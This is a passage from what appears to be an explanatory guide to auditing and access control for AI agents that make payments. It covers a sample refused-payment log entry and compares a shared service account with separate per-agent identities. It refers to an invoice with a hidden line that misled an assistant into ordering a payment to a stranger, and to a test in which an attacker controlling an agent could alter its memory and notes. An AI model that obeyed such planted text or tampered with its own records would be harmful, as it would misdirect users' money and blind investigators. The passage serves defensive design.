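Blaming someone afterwards is useful only if the damage can be repaired. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a wiki lets strangers edit its pages but not its history, so it can restore a damaged page and then suspend whoever damaged it. A bank transfer is harder to undo, so Alice needs limits on payments as well as a record of them.

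### What the audit record needs

Horton would correctly record that the payments agent sent the €480 order and that the assistant requested it. It would not record that an invoice had misled the assistant. For that, the log needs details of the action and the source of its values. The gate's entry for the refused order might be:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:02:14Z",
  "workflow": "invoice-81",
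  "subject": "alice",
  "actor": "payments-agent/copy-2",
  "requested_by": "assistant/copy-1",
  "grant": "g-118",
  "parent_grant": "g-104",
  "action": "send_payment",
  "payee": "account-of-stranger",
  "payee_source": "invoice-81",
  "amount_eur": 480,
  "approval": null,
  "decision": "refused",
  "rule": "payee-must-be-birch"
}
```

An investigator can use the grant numbers in this entry to find the handoff, and the payee's source to find the hidden line. A system that does not track where values came from can at least list the documents the assistant had read. The log should also record the policy and model versions, since either may have changed before anyone investigates. If the gate allowed an order, the log must also include the bank's reply, because a permitted payment may not have gone through.

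Software outside the agents has to write these entries and keep them where no agent can change them. In Okta's takeover test, an attacker who controlled the agent could alter or delete its long-term memory and daily notes, so an investigator could not have relied on them. The log should contain a token's number or digest instead of the token itself, so that a thief who reads the log cannot use the token.

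### What a shared service account hides

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. Operators sometimes let many programs share one because a single account is easier to set up and maintain. Suppose all the operator's programs log in to the bank with a service account called "operator-payments". The table shows what the bank would record for four payments to Birch Ltd.

| What happened | Log with a shared account | Log with separate identities |
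|---|---|---|
| The payments agent pays Alice's invoice | operator-payments, €420 | payments-agent/copy-2, for Alice, €420 |
| A second copy pays the same invoice again | operator-payments, €420 | payments-agent/copy-3, for Alice, €420 |
| Carl's reporting agent sends a payment it has no right to make | operator-payments, €420 | reporting-agent, for Carl, refused |
| One of the operator's engineers sends a payment by hand | operator-payments, €420 | engineer's name, €420 |

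With the shared account, the bank has four identical entries and can't tell which customer each was for or whether a person was involved. It also can't refuse the reporting agent's payment, because the account has permission to pay Birch Ltd. To stop the reporting agent, the operator must change the shared credential or disable the account, which interrupts payments for every customer.

The operator's logs may fill some of these gaps if each program recorded its orders. The investigator would then have to match the logs by time and amount, which fails when two programs send the same amount within a few seconds. A program that an attacker controls might not have recorded its order. A workflow number on each order makes matching easier, but the program that uses the shared account can put another workflow's number on its order.

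Tracing is also harder when several organisations run the agents. Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into those that one organisation governs, those in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If one operator runs both the assistant and the payments agent, it can read both logs. If another company runs the payments agent, the operator needs to agree with it before any incident on what that company will log, how long it will keep the records and who may see them. If the assistant finds a payments agent on the open internet, Alice may see a payment on her bank statement and have nobody to ask about it.
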